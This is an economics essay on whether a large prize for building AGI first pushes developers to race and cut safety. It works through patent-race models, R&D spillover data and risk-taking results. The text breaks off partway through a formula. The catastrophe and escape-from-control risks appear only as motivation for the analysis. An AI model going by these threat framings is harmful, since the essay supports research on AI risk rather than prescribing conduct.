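# Patent races, AGI windfalls and the incentive to trade safety for speed

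## The claim that a prize for being first makes AI development faster and less safe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that would match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one. The first to succeed may gain very large profits, a dominant market position, political power, or even a lasting share of the world's wealth. The word "prize" covers all of these.

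Economists have argued since the eighteenth century about whether such prizes bring useful inventions or a wasteful race, mostly in connection with patents, which give an inventor a temporary monopoly. With AGI, the question is how developers will behave if the first to build it can expect an enormous share of the future. The potential harm is greater, because a powerful system that escapes its makers' control could be catastrophic, and a developer in a hurry has less time to prevent that.

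One common answer is dangerous speed. It rests on four claims, and each could turn out true or false on its own:

1. A larger prize draws more effort into the race.
2. The effort comes to more than society would choose.
3. Developers buy part of the extra speed with safety.
4. The gains people expect from AGI are a prize of this kind.

A larger prize may not draw more effort. Machlup, in *An Economic Review of the Patent System*, a 1958 study for a US Senate subcommittee, pointed out that if the number of capable researchers could never change, no incentive could increase research at all. In AI, a bigger prize would then raise salaries without speeding up development. Machlup thought the supply of talent was fairly fixed in the short run but could expand over longer periods by drawing people away from other work.

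Whether the effort is excessive depends on the value of that other work. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, showed that rivals pursuing the same discovery can put more into it than is good for them as a group or for society.

Speed reduces safety only if the two compete for something, and in AI they plausibly do. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that research on stronger models and research on safety use the same chips. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), teams skimp on precautions to finish first. Going faster may also raise a developer's risk even if it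 never cuts its safety budget, because its safety researchers have fewer months to learn before each stronger model arrives. Gan's main model works this way, with every lab's safety share fixed.

Researchers disagree most about the gains from AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as strictly winner-take-all, so the prospect of coming second makes waiting less valuable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* leaves open the key issue of whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage. Gan takes a middle position, in which arriving first helps but customers may switch to a later model. If rivals caught up within weeks and customers switched freely, the prize for being first could be rather small even if the market for AGI were vast.

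### Why inventors may earn too little

Much of the economics of invention starts from the opposite worry, that inventors have too little incentive. A person's private return is what she gains from her work, and the social return is what everyone gains, including her. Someone who works out how to fix a common dishwasher fault and posts a video saves herself a repair bill of perhaps $150. The social return also includes the repair bills that the ten thousand strangers who watch it avoid.

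The strangers' savings are an externality, an effect on other people for which the person who caused it is neither paid nor charged. Machlup gives the example of a beautiful new house. The buyer pays the builder for what the house is worth to him, while the neighbours enjoy the sight of it for free. An ugly house also creates an externality, because the builder ignores the harm to the neighbours.

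Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the standard account of why a market economy does too little research. Research is risky, and insuring inventors against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. Competitors can also learn the results from the product or from staff who change jobs. In Arrow's example, one inventor discovers that a metal resists heat, and another uses that finding by testing related metals. Patent law cannot realistically make people pay for every such use. Knowledge also costs very little to share, so society does best when everyone can use it free, but then the inventor cannot sell it.

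Arrow's analysis also tentatively suggests a bias against major inventions. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $10. An invention that cuts the cost to $9 lets the inventor charge manufacturers a royalty of $1 a unit. The price stays at $10, so the inventor collects the whole gain. If an invention instead cuts the cost to $1, the most profitable price may be $6. The inventor then earns $5 a unit, and buyers save $4 a unit that the inventor cannot capture. By this reasoning, if AGI turned out to be the most useful invention in history, its developers might be underpaid no matter how rich they became.

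The usual remedy is to let inventors profit from their inventions, through patents or a head start. Kitch's *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* summarises the theory that this reward brings private investment in invention closer to its social value. The reward may have to look extravagant. Machlup describes the argument that few people will risk their whole stake without a good chance of getting back much more, so the possible gain has to resemble the first prize in a lottery.

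An owner who charges for knowledge keeps some people from using it. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) uses Eli Whitney to show how ownership can both encourage invention and restrict its use. Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794, then spent years, largely in vain, pursuing people who copied it. His failure probably discouraged other inventors, but if he had got the terms he wanted, he would have held back the great expansion of cotton that followed. Arrow concluded that government or some other non-profit body needs to finance research.

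### When being first pays more than it is worth

Arrow's comparison of incentives leaves out the possibility that a rival inventor is about to make the same discovery. If a rival is a month behind, society gets the invention only a month sooner because of the winner's speed, but the winner's reward may be the entire market for years.

Hirshleifer made a related point with a horse race. The race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. An owner who feels sure of his horse expects to win $90 by betting on it, which is too little to pay for the race alone. But several owners, each just as sure, will pay for it together. Their bets only move money between people, so society spends $100 to learn something worth $5. When a discovery changes what people produce, however, it brings a real gain as well as transfers, so Hirshleifer concluded that there can be either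 too much research or too little.

Economists use the term "business stealing" for the part of a competitor's gain that is only a rival's loss. A second ice-cream van on a small beach may earn a good income by taking half of the first van's customers, even though people eat hardly any more ice cream than before. Part of what a lab gains by reaching AGI a month before its rival is also business stealing.

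A race like this can happen even if everyone in it acts sensibly. When the front rows at a concert stand up, everyone behind has to stand too. They all see about as well as they did sitting down, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. This is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In Gan's model, each racing lab likewise picks the pace that suits it best given the pace of the others, and they all go faster than they would if they chose one pace together.

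Even a developer with no rivals would have some reason to hurry, because people value money less the later it comes. At 3 percent a year, the discount rate Gan uses, $100 due in a year is worth about $97 today. A fast pace therefore does not by itself prove that a prize for being first is the cause.

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. An old boiler with a hazard rate of 1 percent a month has about an 11 percent chance of breaking down within a year. The figure is less than 12 percent because the monthly rate applies only while the boiler is still working. Gan describes the risk of an AI catastrophe as a hazard rate that rises with the capability of the models and the speed of progress, and falls as safety researchers learn.

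A lab that caused a catastrophe would lose everything it had at stake. Other labs would lose their stakes too, and people outside the industry would lose far more. A lab that considers only its own payoff ignores the losses to others when it decides how fast to go. Gan calls these ignored losses the hazard externality.

### Size, gap and sensitivity to speed

"A huge prize" can mean several things, and not all of them reward speed. Suppose three runners compete for a purse of $900. If each receives $300 whatever happens, nobody has a reason to run fast. The prize gap, meaning the difference between what the winner and a loser receive, is zero. If the first to finish takes all $900, the gap is $900. If the organisers instead give the $900 to a runner whose name they draw from a hat, the gap is still $900, but nobody has a reason to run fast because speed doesn't affect who wins.

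In a winner-take-all race, the difference between winning and losing is the whole prize, and the developer that finishes first is certain to get it. The incentive to win then depends only on the size of the prize, which may be why people so often discuss size alone.

Gan's model treats the features separately. If no catastrophe happens, every lab receives an amount *B*, and the winner receives a further *Π*. The gap between winning and losing is therefore *Π*, and the total for *N* labs is *Π* + *N* × *B*. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, where *κ* (kappa) is the sensitivity to speed. At *κ* = 0 every lab has the same chance of winning, and as *κ* grows the first to arrive becomes almost certain to win. At Gan's central value of 0.075, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are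 level.

By a rough calculation from these figures, a one-month head start raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points when three labs are level. If the gap were $300 billion, that month would be worth about $5 billion. Halving either the gap or *κ* would roughly halve that value.

Suppose instead that every lab would receive an extra $1 trillion, win or lose, as long as no catastrophe happened. The total prize would be far larger, but the better odds from a month's head start would still be worth $5 billion. A lab would lose $1 trillion more in a catastrophe, so on balance it would have reason to slow down.

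Gan's payoffs also imply that if *Π* and *B* both grew tenfold, no lab would change its pace, since the gain from speed and the loss from catastrophe would grow together. A larger prize may still draw more effort, because this result depends on a simplification. In the model, going faster raises the risk of catastrophe but costs no money. In Loury's patent race, firms spend money on research, and a bigger prize justifies spending more. Real AI developers face both the risk and the expense, so a larger total prize could well pull more investment into the industry without making any single lab more willing to risk catastrophe.

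The difference between size and gap also matters to the case for rewarding inventors. Arrow's argument supports letting people who do useful work keep enough of its value to make the work worthwhile, but it doesn't justify giving nothing to a lab that finishes a month late.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model can show under which conditions a prize gives self-interested developers a reason to cut corners, but data are needed to measure how strong that reason is in practice. Records of ordinary research can help because they cover many past races in which the reward for being first varied. They come mostly from fields where a botched result does not endanger everyone, so they are more informative about effort and careless work than about catastrophe.

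Calibrated models give numerical estimates for the theory, but these depend on the models' inputs. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research on stronger models, then calculates how sensitive the prize must be to speed for that choice to make sense. The resulting value of this sensitivity, *κ*, holds only if labs behave as assumed, and nobody has measured it directly.

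Experiments can change the reward while keeping everything else constant. According to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in earlier contest experiments often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. The paper's own experiment is a two-player race in which unsafe moves bring faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but raise a player's own chance of a setback if that player wins or ties. The setback affects only that player, so the game can test whether competition makes people risk their own winnings. It provides weaker evidence of what they would do when most of the harm falls on others.

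The only evidence about the actual race is how AI developers behave, including how they raise money, when they release models and which safety promises they keep. This evidence is also the hardest to interpret, because a company that hurries may want the prize or may fear what a less careful rival would do with it.

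## Patent-race models and why firms spend too much

Economists built the first formal models of patent races around 1980. The models deal only with how much rivals spend to be first and whether getting the discovery sooner is worth that much to society. In these models, the discovery is harmless and nobody cuts corners.

### Loury's race

In Loury's model, *n* labs want to make the same discovery. Each pays a sum *x* for research at the start and can't get it back. The payment determines *h*, the lab's hazard rate for success. At a rate of 0.1 a year, a lab takes ten years on average to succeed. A larger payment raises *h*, though after some point each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The first lab to succeed receives *V*, and the others receive nothing.

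With *n* equal labs, the chance that nobody has succeeded before date *t* is *e*^(−*nht*). Multiplying this by *h* gives one lab's chance of winning per unit of time at that date. Multiplying again by *e*^(−*rt*) converts the prize into today's money at a discount rate of *r*. Added up over all dates, the result is *h*/(*r* + *nh*), so the lab's expected payoff is

*V* × *h* / (*r* + *nh*) − *x*

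Now let one lab spend a dollar more, and write *h*′ for the extra discovery rate that this dollar buys. The lab's expected winnings rise by

*V* × *h*′ × (*r* + (*n* − 1)*h*) / (*r* + *nh*)²

A lab that cares only about its own payoff keeps spending until this figure falls to one dollar. For society, it makes no difference which lab wins. The labs' combined expected winnings are *V* × *nh*/(*r* + *nh*), and the same extra dollar raises them by only

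*V* × *h*′ × *r* / (*r* + *nh*)²

The labs would do best as a group if each stopped spending when this smaller figure reached one dollar. At equal effort, then, the private return on the last dollar is larger than the social return by a factor of

(*r* + (*n* − 1)*h*) / *r*

The extra term, (*n* − 1)*h*, represents business stealing. It corresponds exactly to the expected winnings the other *n* − 1 labs lose when one lab speeds up.

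Suppose three labs each have a rate of 0.1, the prize is 100 and the discount rate is 5 percent. Each lab's expected winnings are 28.6. If one lab raises its rate to 0.11, its expected winnings rise by about 2.0. About 1.6 of that comes from its two rivals, and the remaining 0.4 is society's gain from getting the discovery sooner. The lab would therefore pay up to five times what the improvement is worth to society, which is the factor in the formula: (0.05 + 0.2)/0.05 = 5.

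With a single lab the factor is 1, and private and social incentives match. The factor also shrinks when delay does more harm. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the same three labs would overvalue speed by a factor of 2 instead of 5, so someone who thinks each year without the discovery is a great loss should find the race less wasteful.

The factor does not include the size of the prize, because *V* multiplies both returns. A larger prize does harm indirectly, by making each lab spend more. That raises *h*, and when a rival is likely to finish soon, there is more business to steal.

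### How many labs enter

The number of labs has been fixed so far, but the waste can become much larger if anyone who expects a profit can join. In this example, the prize is still 100 and the discount rate is still 5 percent, and every lab costs 5 and has a discovery rate of 0.1 a year. The surplus for society is the expected present value of the discovery minus the total cost of the labs.

| Labs | Average wait for the discovery | Expected profit per lab | Surplus for society |
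|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| 2 | 5 years | 35.0 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 23.6 | 70.7 |
| 4 | 2.5 years | 17.2 | 68.9 |
| 10 | 1 year | 4.5 | 45.2 |
| 19 | 6 months | 0.1 | 2.4 |

Three labs are best. But a fourth lab can expect to win 22.2 for an outlay of 5, so it joins. Of that 22.2, 19 comes from the expected winnings of the three existing labs, and only 3.2 comes from the earlier discovery. Labs keep entering until there are nineteen, since a twentieth would expect to win 4.9, slightly less than its outlay. Going from three labs to nineteen costs 80 and brings the discovery forward by nearly three years, which is worth about 12 in today's money.

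If the prize doubles to 200, 39 labs enter, but the best number of labs rises only from three to four. Four labs would leave a surplus of about 158, while 39 leave about 2, roughly the same surplus as under the smaller prize.

The algebra explains why the two numbers move so differently. Labs enter until expected winnings equal the cost, *V* × *h*/(*r* + *nh*) = *x*, which gives

number that enter = *V*/*x* − *r*/*h*

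The best number is where one more lab adds just as much to society as it costs, *V* × *h* × *r*/(*r* + *nh*)² = *x*, which gives

best number = √(*Vr*/(*xh*)) − *r*/*h*

In the example, 19.5 labs would enter and the best number for society is 2.7, or nineteen and three in whole labs. Entry grows in proportion to the prize, while the best number grows roughly with its square root. Each extra lab adds little for society once the others have made the wait short, but an entrant gets a share of the whole prize even if it hardly changes the wait. With a prize of 10,000, the best number would be 31 labs, but 1,999 would enter and spend 9,995 between them.

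No industry could keep adding labs at a constant cost of 5 each. Machlup's point about scarce talent implies that, long before the two-thousandth lab, part of the spending would only raise salaries. The example's estimate of waste assumes that every dollar buys resources that could have been used for something else.

In Loury's own version, labs also choose how much to spend. If each extra dollar always buys less speed than the last, tiny labs are the most efficient, and there is no limit to how many enter. If a lab must spend a sizeable amount before its spending becomes effective, a finite number enter and compete away the expected profit. These labs stay smaller than the size at which a dollar buys the most speed, which Loury calls excess capacity, so society ends up with too many labs that are each too small.

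### Paying up front or paying as you go

Loury's labs pay for everything on the first day. In practice, a company pays its researchers month by month and can stop when someone else wins. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, therefore made *x* a running cost that every lab pays until the first one succeeds. With an optional set-up cost *F*, the expected payoff becomes

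(*Vh* − *x*) / (*r* + *nh*) − *F*

Loury found that each lab spends less as the number of rivals grows, but with a running cost, each lab spends more per year. Loury also found excess capacity under free entry, whereas with a running cost, labs become larger than their most efficient size. The change doesn't affect Loury's main conclusions that a fixed number of labs spend too much and that free entry brings in too many.

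The reversal comes from how labs pay for research. In Loury's model, more rivals make an extra dollar less likely to pay off, and the lab has to spend it whoever wins. In Lee and Wilde's model, the lab pays a running cost that ends when a rival succeeds. According to *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985), a lab in Lee and Wilde's model speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals the prize minus the expected profit from staying in the race. A lab that wins now gives up its chance of winning later, and since more rivals make that chance worth less, they also make the lab willing to pay more to win now.

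A numerical example illustrates the difference between yearly and total spending. The prize is still 100 and the discount rate is still 5 percent, but there is no set-up cost, and a lab's yearly cost is 250 times the square of its discovery rate, so a rate of 0.1 costs 2.5 a year.

| Labs | Rate each lab chooses | Rate best for society | Yearly spending per lab | Average length of the race | Expected total per lab |
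|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 2.5 | 10 years | 25 |
| 2 | 0.146 | 0.078 | 5.3 | 3.4 years | 18 |
| 3 | 0.164 | 0.067 | 6.8 | 2.0 years | 14 |

With three labs instead of one, each lab spends nearly three times as much per year but less in total, because the race ends much sooner. Vickers warns against confusing annual spending with total spending. Economists had described Lee and Wilde's result as the opposite of Loury's, but Lee and Wilde's concerns spending per year and Loury's concerns a one-off payment. The labs' combined total spending rises from 25 with one lab to 41 with three. Each of the three labs also works about two and a half times as fast as would be best for them as a group.

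Vickers tried combining both kinds of cost, so that a company buys laboratories and equipment at the start and pays researchers until the race ends. Even after some simplifications, he could not establish whether more rivals would make each firm invest more or less. An AI company also buys chips in advance and pays salaries as it goes, so we can't tell from these models whether one more competitor would raise or lower each existing lab's budget. In all of them, though, competitors together overspend when the winner's prize equals the value of the discovery.

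### Useful duplication and wasteful duplication

Having several labs work on the same problem can be worthwhile, since any one of them may fail. Suppose each lab gets a single attempt, with a 50 percent chance of success that doesn't depend on the others. An attempt costs 10 and the discovery is worth 100. One lab yields an expected surplus of 40, two yield 55, three yield 57.5 and four yield 53.75, so three is again the best number for society.

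If chance decides who gets the prize when several labs succeed, nine labs will enter. The ninth raises the chance that anyone succeeds only from 99.6 to 99.8 percent, but its expected winnings are 11. The surplus falls to about 10. Speed plays no part in this example, so excessive entry can occur without a race against the clock, as long as one entrant can win the prize from another.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked what problems remain if the number of labs is right and the winner receives the full social value of the result. In their model, two labs each choose a research project. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, because a second-best way of making the same thing has no use. Society therefore gains the same whether one lab succeeds, the other does or both do, but the labs care a great deal which of these happens.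 Dasgupta and Maskin found that this difference alone makes the labs work too fast, take too many risks and choose projects that are too similar.

The similarity of the labs' methods is perhaps the least obvious of these. Suppose method A has a 60 percent chance of working and method B an independent 40 percent chance, at the same cost. If both labs use A, they succeed or fail together, and each has a 30 percent chance of the prize. A lab that switches to B has a 16 percent chance of winning because B works and A fails, plus a 12 percent chance of winning when both work, since each lab is then equally likely to get the prize. Its total chance falls to 28 percent, so it stays with A, even though switching would raise the chance that at least one lab succeeds from 60 to 76 percent.

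The history of science contains many near-simultaneous discoveries, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "multiples". Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor that says perhaps 25 organisations could have built one by the end of 1947, once they knew it was possible. They also quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who thought that if Watson and Crick had not found the structure of DNA, someone else, most likely Linus Pauling, would have done so very soon. These cases fit the theory because the world would have had the discovery almost as soon without the winner. There was probably more duplication than they show, because historians seldom record the teams that tried and failed.

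### Too much risk or too little

Dasgupta and Stiglitz reached a different conclusion about risk in 1980. They found that competing firms may do research too fast and take *too little* risk. Risk here means uncertainty about when a project will succeed or how good the result will be, not danger to anyone.

A lab that expects to win a race may take less risk than would be best for society. Suppose a rival will finish in exactly five and a half years. The lab can choose a steady plan that takes five years or a gamble that is equally likely to take three or seven. The gamble is slightly better for society, worth 81 in today's money against 78 for the steady plan, because if it goes badly, the rival's discovery arrives only six months later than the steady plan's would have. The lab still refuses the gamble, because it would cut the lab's own expected winnings from 78 to 43.

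A lab that expects to lose, by contrast, has reason to gamble. Suppose its rival will finish in five years and its own steady plan takes six. A gamble with a one-in-three chance of finishing in four years, and otherwise ten, is worth about 27 to the lab but only 1.3 to society, which gets the result at most one year sooner. The lab would therefore pay up to twenty times the gamble's value to society. If the gamble fails, finishing four years later than the steady plan makes no difference to the lab, because it would have lost anyway.

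Neither example covers labs that start level. On that case, De Meza and Klette (1986), in *Is the market biased against risky R&D?*, contradicted Dasgupta and Stiglitz. They studied a winner-take-all race in which a project is equally likely to finish early or late by any given amount, and showed that labs never take less risk than society would want and may take more. Dasgupta and Maskin also found that two evenly matched labs take too much risk, so taking too little looks like the more special case. The finding that research is too fast doesn't depend on this dispute.

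### When labs can see who is ahead

In the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde, no lab can be ahead, because a lab's chance of success tomorrow depends on its spending and not on what it has already learned. A lab that has worked for nine years is no closer to the discovery than one that started this morning and spends at the same rate. If past progress matters and rivals can observe it, some labs may give up, and spending can fall sharply.

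Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), began with two labs whose chance of success grows with experience. The prize is large enough for one lab to profit, but both would expect to lose money if both stayed until the end. If one lab starts slightly earlier, the other never enters the race, however small the first lab's lead.

The outcome of the race can be worked out by reasoning backwards from a later point. Both labs would lose money at first, while they are inexperienced, in the hope of earning it back. The leader would always be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit from continuing, even against a rival. From then on it would certainly not quit, so the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to. Both labs can foresee this, so the follower stays out to save its money, even though its chance of making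 the discovery, which depends partly on luck, might have been almost as good as the leader's.

The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader. In another version of the model, a lab has to make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one. A less experienced lab may get lucky and finish the preliminary stage first, and the former leader may then quit. Two labs can therefore compete hard for a while even though they can't both profitably stay in the race until the end.

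Secrecy can also keep a race going. Suppose each lab sees its rival's progress only at the end of every period. In each period it can take one step towards the discovery for 6, or two steps for 15. If the prize is 100 and both labs have six steps left, Fudenberg and colleagues' formulas imply that both take two steps per period. Each spends 45 for an even chance of winning 100, so together they spend 90 and finish in three periods. A lab without a rival would take six periods and spend 36.

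A lab that falls two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader slows to the less expensive pace. If the gap is one step, both labs act unpredictably: the follower sometimes quits and sometimes sprints, and the leader sometimes sprints in case the follower does. The sooner the labs learn of each other's progress, the smaller the lead needed to win. If they could watch each other continuously, any lead would end the contest.

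In this model, a bigger prize changes nothing when the gap is two steps or more. When the labs are level, doubling the prize to 200 extends the sprint from the last six steps to the last twelve. A bigger prize also makes a narrow leader less likely to take the cheap pace. With three steps to go and a one-step lead, the leader takes it 43 percent of the time when the prize is 100 and 18 percent of the time when it is 200. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that the extra competition is bad for society in this model unless the earlier discovery is worth the added cost.

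The result about tiny leads also depends on the prize being fairly modest. If the prize is large enough for both labs to profit even when neither quits, the follower has no reason to drop out. The prospect of laggards dropping out is therefore less reassuring for a very valuable discovery than for an ordinary one.

Vickers, partly with Christopher Harris, studied races in which each lab can keep adjusting its effort in response to the other. When the race involves no chance, one lab usually dominates and can behave as if its rival did not exist, except perhaps at the very start. Which lab dominates depends on their positions in the race and on how much each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A lab that values the prize more can dominate from further back.

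When a model includes chance, the lab that is behind may keep trying, but at a slower pace. In one of Vickers's models, the prize goes to the first lab to get a given number of stages ahead, as in a tug-of-war. The labs compete hard only while they are close together, and both reduce their effort markedly once one gets ahead. In another, the winner is the first to complete a fixed number of stages. The labs try hardest, and their spending is most wasteful, when they are close to each other and close to the end.

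A company with a monopoly may have little use for a new product but strongly want to keep it from a newcomer. If the monopoly earns 100 and two competitors would earn 40 each, the newcomer gains 40 by winning, while the monopolist avoids losing 60. The monopolist therefore outbids the newcomer in a simple bidding contest, as the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982. Jennifer Reinganum objected that uncertainty about who will succeed can reverse this result. Harris and Vickers found that when both competitors can observe the race, one that aims to prevent the other's victory gains some strategic advantage from that aim.

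### What the result depends on

All of these models assume that the losers' work is worthless. If a losing lab's results help others, its spending is not all wasted, and if those spillovers are large enough, the race may produce less research than would be best for society.

Whether firms spend too much also depends on how the successful ones compete afterwards. In most of these models, one firm receives the whole prize even if another succeeds a moment later. *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, instead assumes that firms with the same innovation undercut each other's prices until none makes a profit, and that each firm can run several projects at once. Under these assumptions, the number of firms has no effect on the amount of research, and firms do less research than society would want.

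The earlier example of 50 percent attempts shows how this can happen. If firms earn nothing when more than one succeeds, an extra attempt earns money only when every other attempt fails. That is also the only case in which society needs it. A third attempt then has an expected reward of 12.5 and costs 10, while a fourth has an expected reward of only 6.25, so firms make the three attempts that are best for society instead of nine. If customers keep some of the benefit, and a lone winner earns 60 instead of 100, firms make only two. Fierce competition after the discovery has removed the business stealing, but inventors now earn too little, which is Arrow's problem.

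The assumption that matters most is that the winner's prize equals the value of the discovery to society. Loury's comparison sets aside any difference between the two, and Dasgupta and Maskin assume explicitly that the winner receives the whole social value. Suppose the winner instead receives *P* and the discovery is worth *S* to society. With a fixed number of equal labs, they spend too much only if

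*P*/*S* > *r* / (*r* + (*n* − 1)*h*)

For three labs, each with a rate of 0.1, and a discount rate of 5 percent, the threshold is one fifth of the value. The labs have too strong an incentive to spend if the winner captures 30 percent, and too weak an incentive if it captures 10 percent.

The result is similar with free entry. In the entry example, the discovery was worth 100 and a prize of 100 attracted nineteen labs. A prize of 20 would attract three, the best number for society, while a prize of 10 would attract one and a prize of 5 none. Business stealing can therefore make up for an inventor's failure to collect the full value of the invention, but the two would cancel out only by luck.

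A prize can also be larger than the value of the discovery if part of it is customers, wealth or power taken from other people. With a prize of 200 for a discovery worth 100, 39 labs would enter and spend 195 between them, leaving society about 96 worse off than if nobody had looked for it.

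## What data on ordinary research say about overinvestment and rushed work

Whether real companies do too much research depends on how much of a discovery's value the winner collects and how much others learn from it, so patent-race models can't answer the question by themselves. Economists have estimated both from company data, and they mostly conclude that companies do too little research. Data on individual races are much scarcer, and the best come from biology, where scientists do the most sought-after work faster but less well.

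### Research that helps other firms

A company's research can take customers from other companies (business stealing), but those companies can also learn from it (knowledge spillovers). If spillovers outweigh business stealing, companies will do too little research, as Arrow expected.

The two effects are hard to tell apart, because the firms that learn most from a company's research are often its competitors. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring how close American firms were in technology (whether they patented in the same fields) and in the market (whether they sold in the same industries). A camera maker and a hospital-scanner maker might use similar sensors but have no customers in common, so research by one would mostly help the other. A cable company and a satellite company might both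 sell internet access but use very different equipment, so research by one would mostly hurt the other.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the analysis on 1,985 firms with data up to 2015. For each firm *i*, they made a list *T*ᵢ of the share of its patents in each of 426 technology classes. The closeness of two firms is then

(*T*ᵢ · *T*ⱼ) / (|*T*ᵢ| × |*T*ⱼ|)

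This measure of closeness equals 1 if the firms have the same mix of patents and 0 if they have no patent class in common. If one firm has all its patents in a single class and another splits its patents evenly between that class and a second one, their closeness is 0.71. The same formula, applied to sales in 473 industries, gives closeness in the market. Lucking and colleagues then calculated two totals of all other firms' accumulated research for each firm, one weighted by closeness in patents and the other by closeness in the market.

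A firm's market value rises when firms working on similar technology do more research, and falls when its market rivals do. But rivals' research has almost no effect on the firm's productivity. This is the pattern we would expect from business stealing, which leaves a firm as efficient as before but reduces its earnings.

A new opportunity could also make a whole field more valuable and lead everyone in it to do more research, which would look like a spillover. Both studies therefore used changes in tax incentives, which affect research spending for reasons that have little to do with new opportunities. In the newer data, the estimated harm from rivals' research stayed about the same under this check. The productivity gain from technological neighbours' research also remained, but the gain in market value fell by two thirds.

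Bloom and colleagues estimated that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it. In the update, an extra dollar of research returns 57.7 percent to society and 13.6 percent to the firm, a ratio of about four, up from three. Small firms' research benefits others less because these firms tend to work in technological niches. A 2007 version of the original study also found spillovers within three high-tech sectors.

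Competition therefore doesn't seem to make research excessive in general, at least for American firms. Business stealing does occur, but spillovers outweigh it. These findings are averages over all the research the firms do, including work on problems that nobody else is trying to solve, so they don't rule out overspending in a single crowded race.

Estimates of the return on ordinary research also leave out any risk of disaster. At a return of 57.7 percent, an extra $1 billion of research is worth $577 million a year to society. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, raising the yearly chance of one by about one in 1.7 million would cancel that gain. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so we can learn little from the returns on ordinary research about whether AGI research is worth its dangers.

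Spillovers may be less desirable in an AGI race than in ordinary research. If one lab's findings leak, its rivals catch up, so being first is worth less and labs have less reason to hurry. But every lab also reaches dangerous capabilities sooner, perhaps before its safety researchers are ready.

### How little innovators keep

Buyers are the other large group who gain from research without paying its full value. The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the gain from new technology American innovators have kept since the Second World War. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of his work by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that they keep about 7 percent at first. That share shrinks by about 20 percent a year as patents expire, imitators arrive and better products appear. Of every $100 that an invention is worth to society in a year, the innovator would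 get $7 at the start and less than $1 ten years later. Over the whole life of the invention, the innovator keeps 2.2 percent.

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators keep only a tiny fraction of the total gain from innovation. Lucking and colleagues measured the return on one more dollar of research, so their figure doesn't have to match his.

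Suppose a fixed number of equal labs compete for a discovery, the winner would collect 2.2 percent of its value, and the discount rate is 5 percent. In Loury's model, the labs spend too much only if each lab's rivals, taken together, would make the discovery within about five and a half months on average. Presumably few ordinary inventions were that close. A race to AGI between labs only a few months apart could meet the condition even if the winner kept no more than innovators usually do.

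The winner's share could also be far from the average. NBER contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and users get nearly all the benefit, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let companies keep a large part. AGI would resemble weather forecasting if rivals could soon copy it and compete on price. If the first developer could keep rivals out, its share might exceed any in Nordhaus's data.

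The prize that people expect drives a race, and they may expect too much. Between 1995 and 2000, the stock market value of computer, software and telecommunications firms rose by roughly $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that a rise this large would make sense if the firms could keep 90 percent of the gains from a large jump in their productivity growth. At the rates he estimated from the past, the gains would have justified a rise of only about $400 billion. He suggested that investors had overestimated how much innovators could keep in an industry where imitators followed so quickly. If AI investors make the same mistake, labs could race hard for a prize that turns out to be small.

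### Whether firms respond to their rivals

The models also predict that firms react to one another's research, but few economists have studied actual races. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) name only three notable exceptions to a mostly theoretical literature, including Cockburn and Henderson's 1994 study of drug research.

Broader company data offer an indirect test. Lucking and colleagues found that when the research of a firm's market rivals is 10 percent higher, the firm's own research is 5.4 percent higher relative to its sales. This fits Lee and Wilde's model, in which a lab works faster when its rival does, better than Loury's, in which the lab spends less. But the link is more than twice as strong with firms that work on similar technologies, which may not be competitors. Part of the pattern may therefore come from firms pursuing the same new opportunities while paying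 little attention to one another.

Firms also obtain fewer patents when their market rivals do more research, as one would expect if rivals sometimes make the same discoveries first. The original study found no such effect. Neither study can show whether firms under pressure work less carefully, because financial accounts and patents record the amount of research a firm does, not its quality.

### Rushed work in structural biology

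Hill and Stein found a field, structural biology, that records the quality of its results. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of large molecules, mostly proteins, which helps other researchers understand diseases and design drugs. The usual method is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and build a model that fits the resulting pattern of spots. A scientist can get a better result by spending longer on the crystal or the model, but another team may publish the structure first.

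In Hill and Stein's theory, a scientist who has started a project chooses how long to work on it, *m*, to make the following as large as possible:

*P* × *Q*(*m*) × *e*^(−*rm*) × *C*(*m*)

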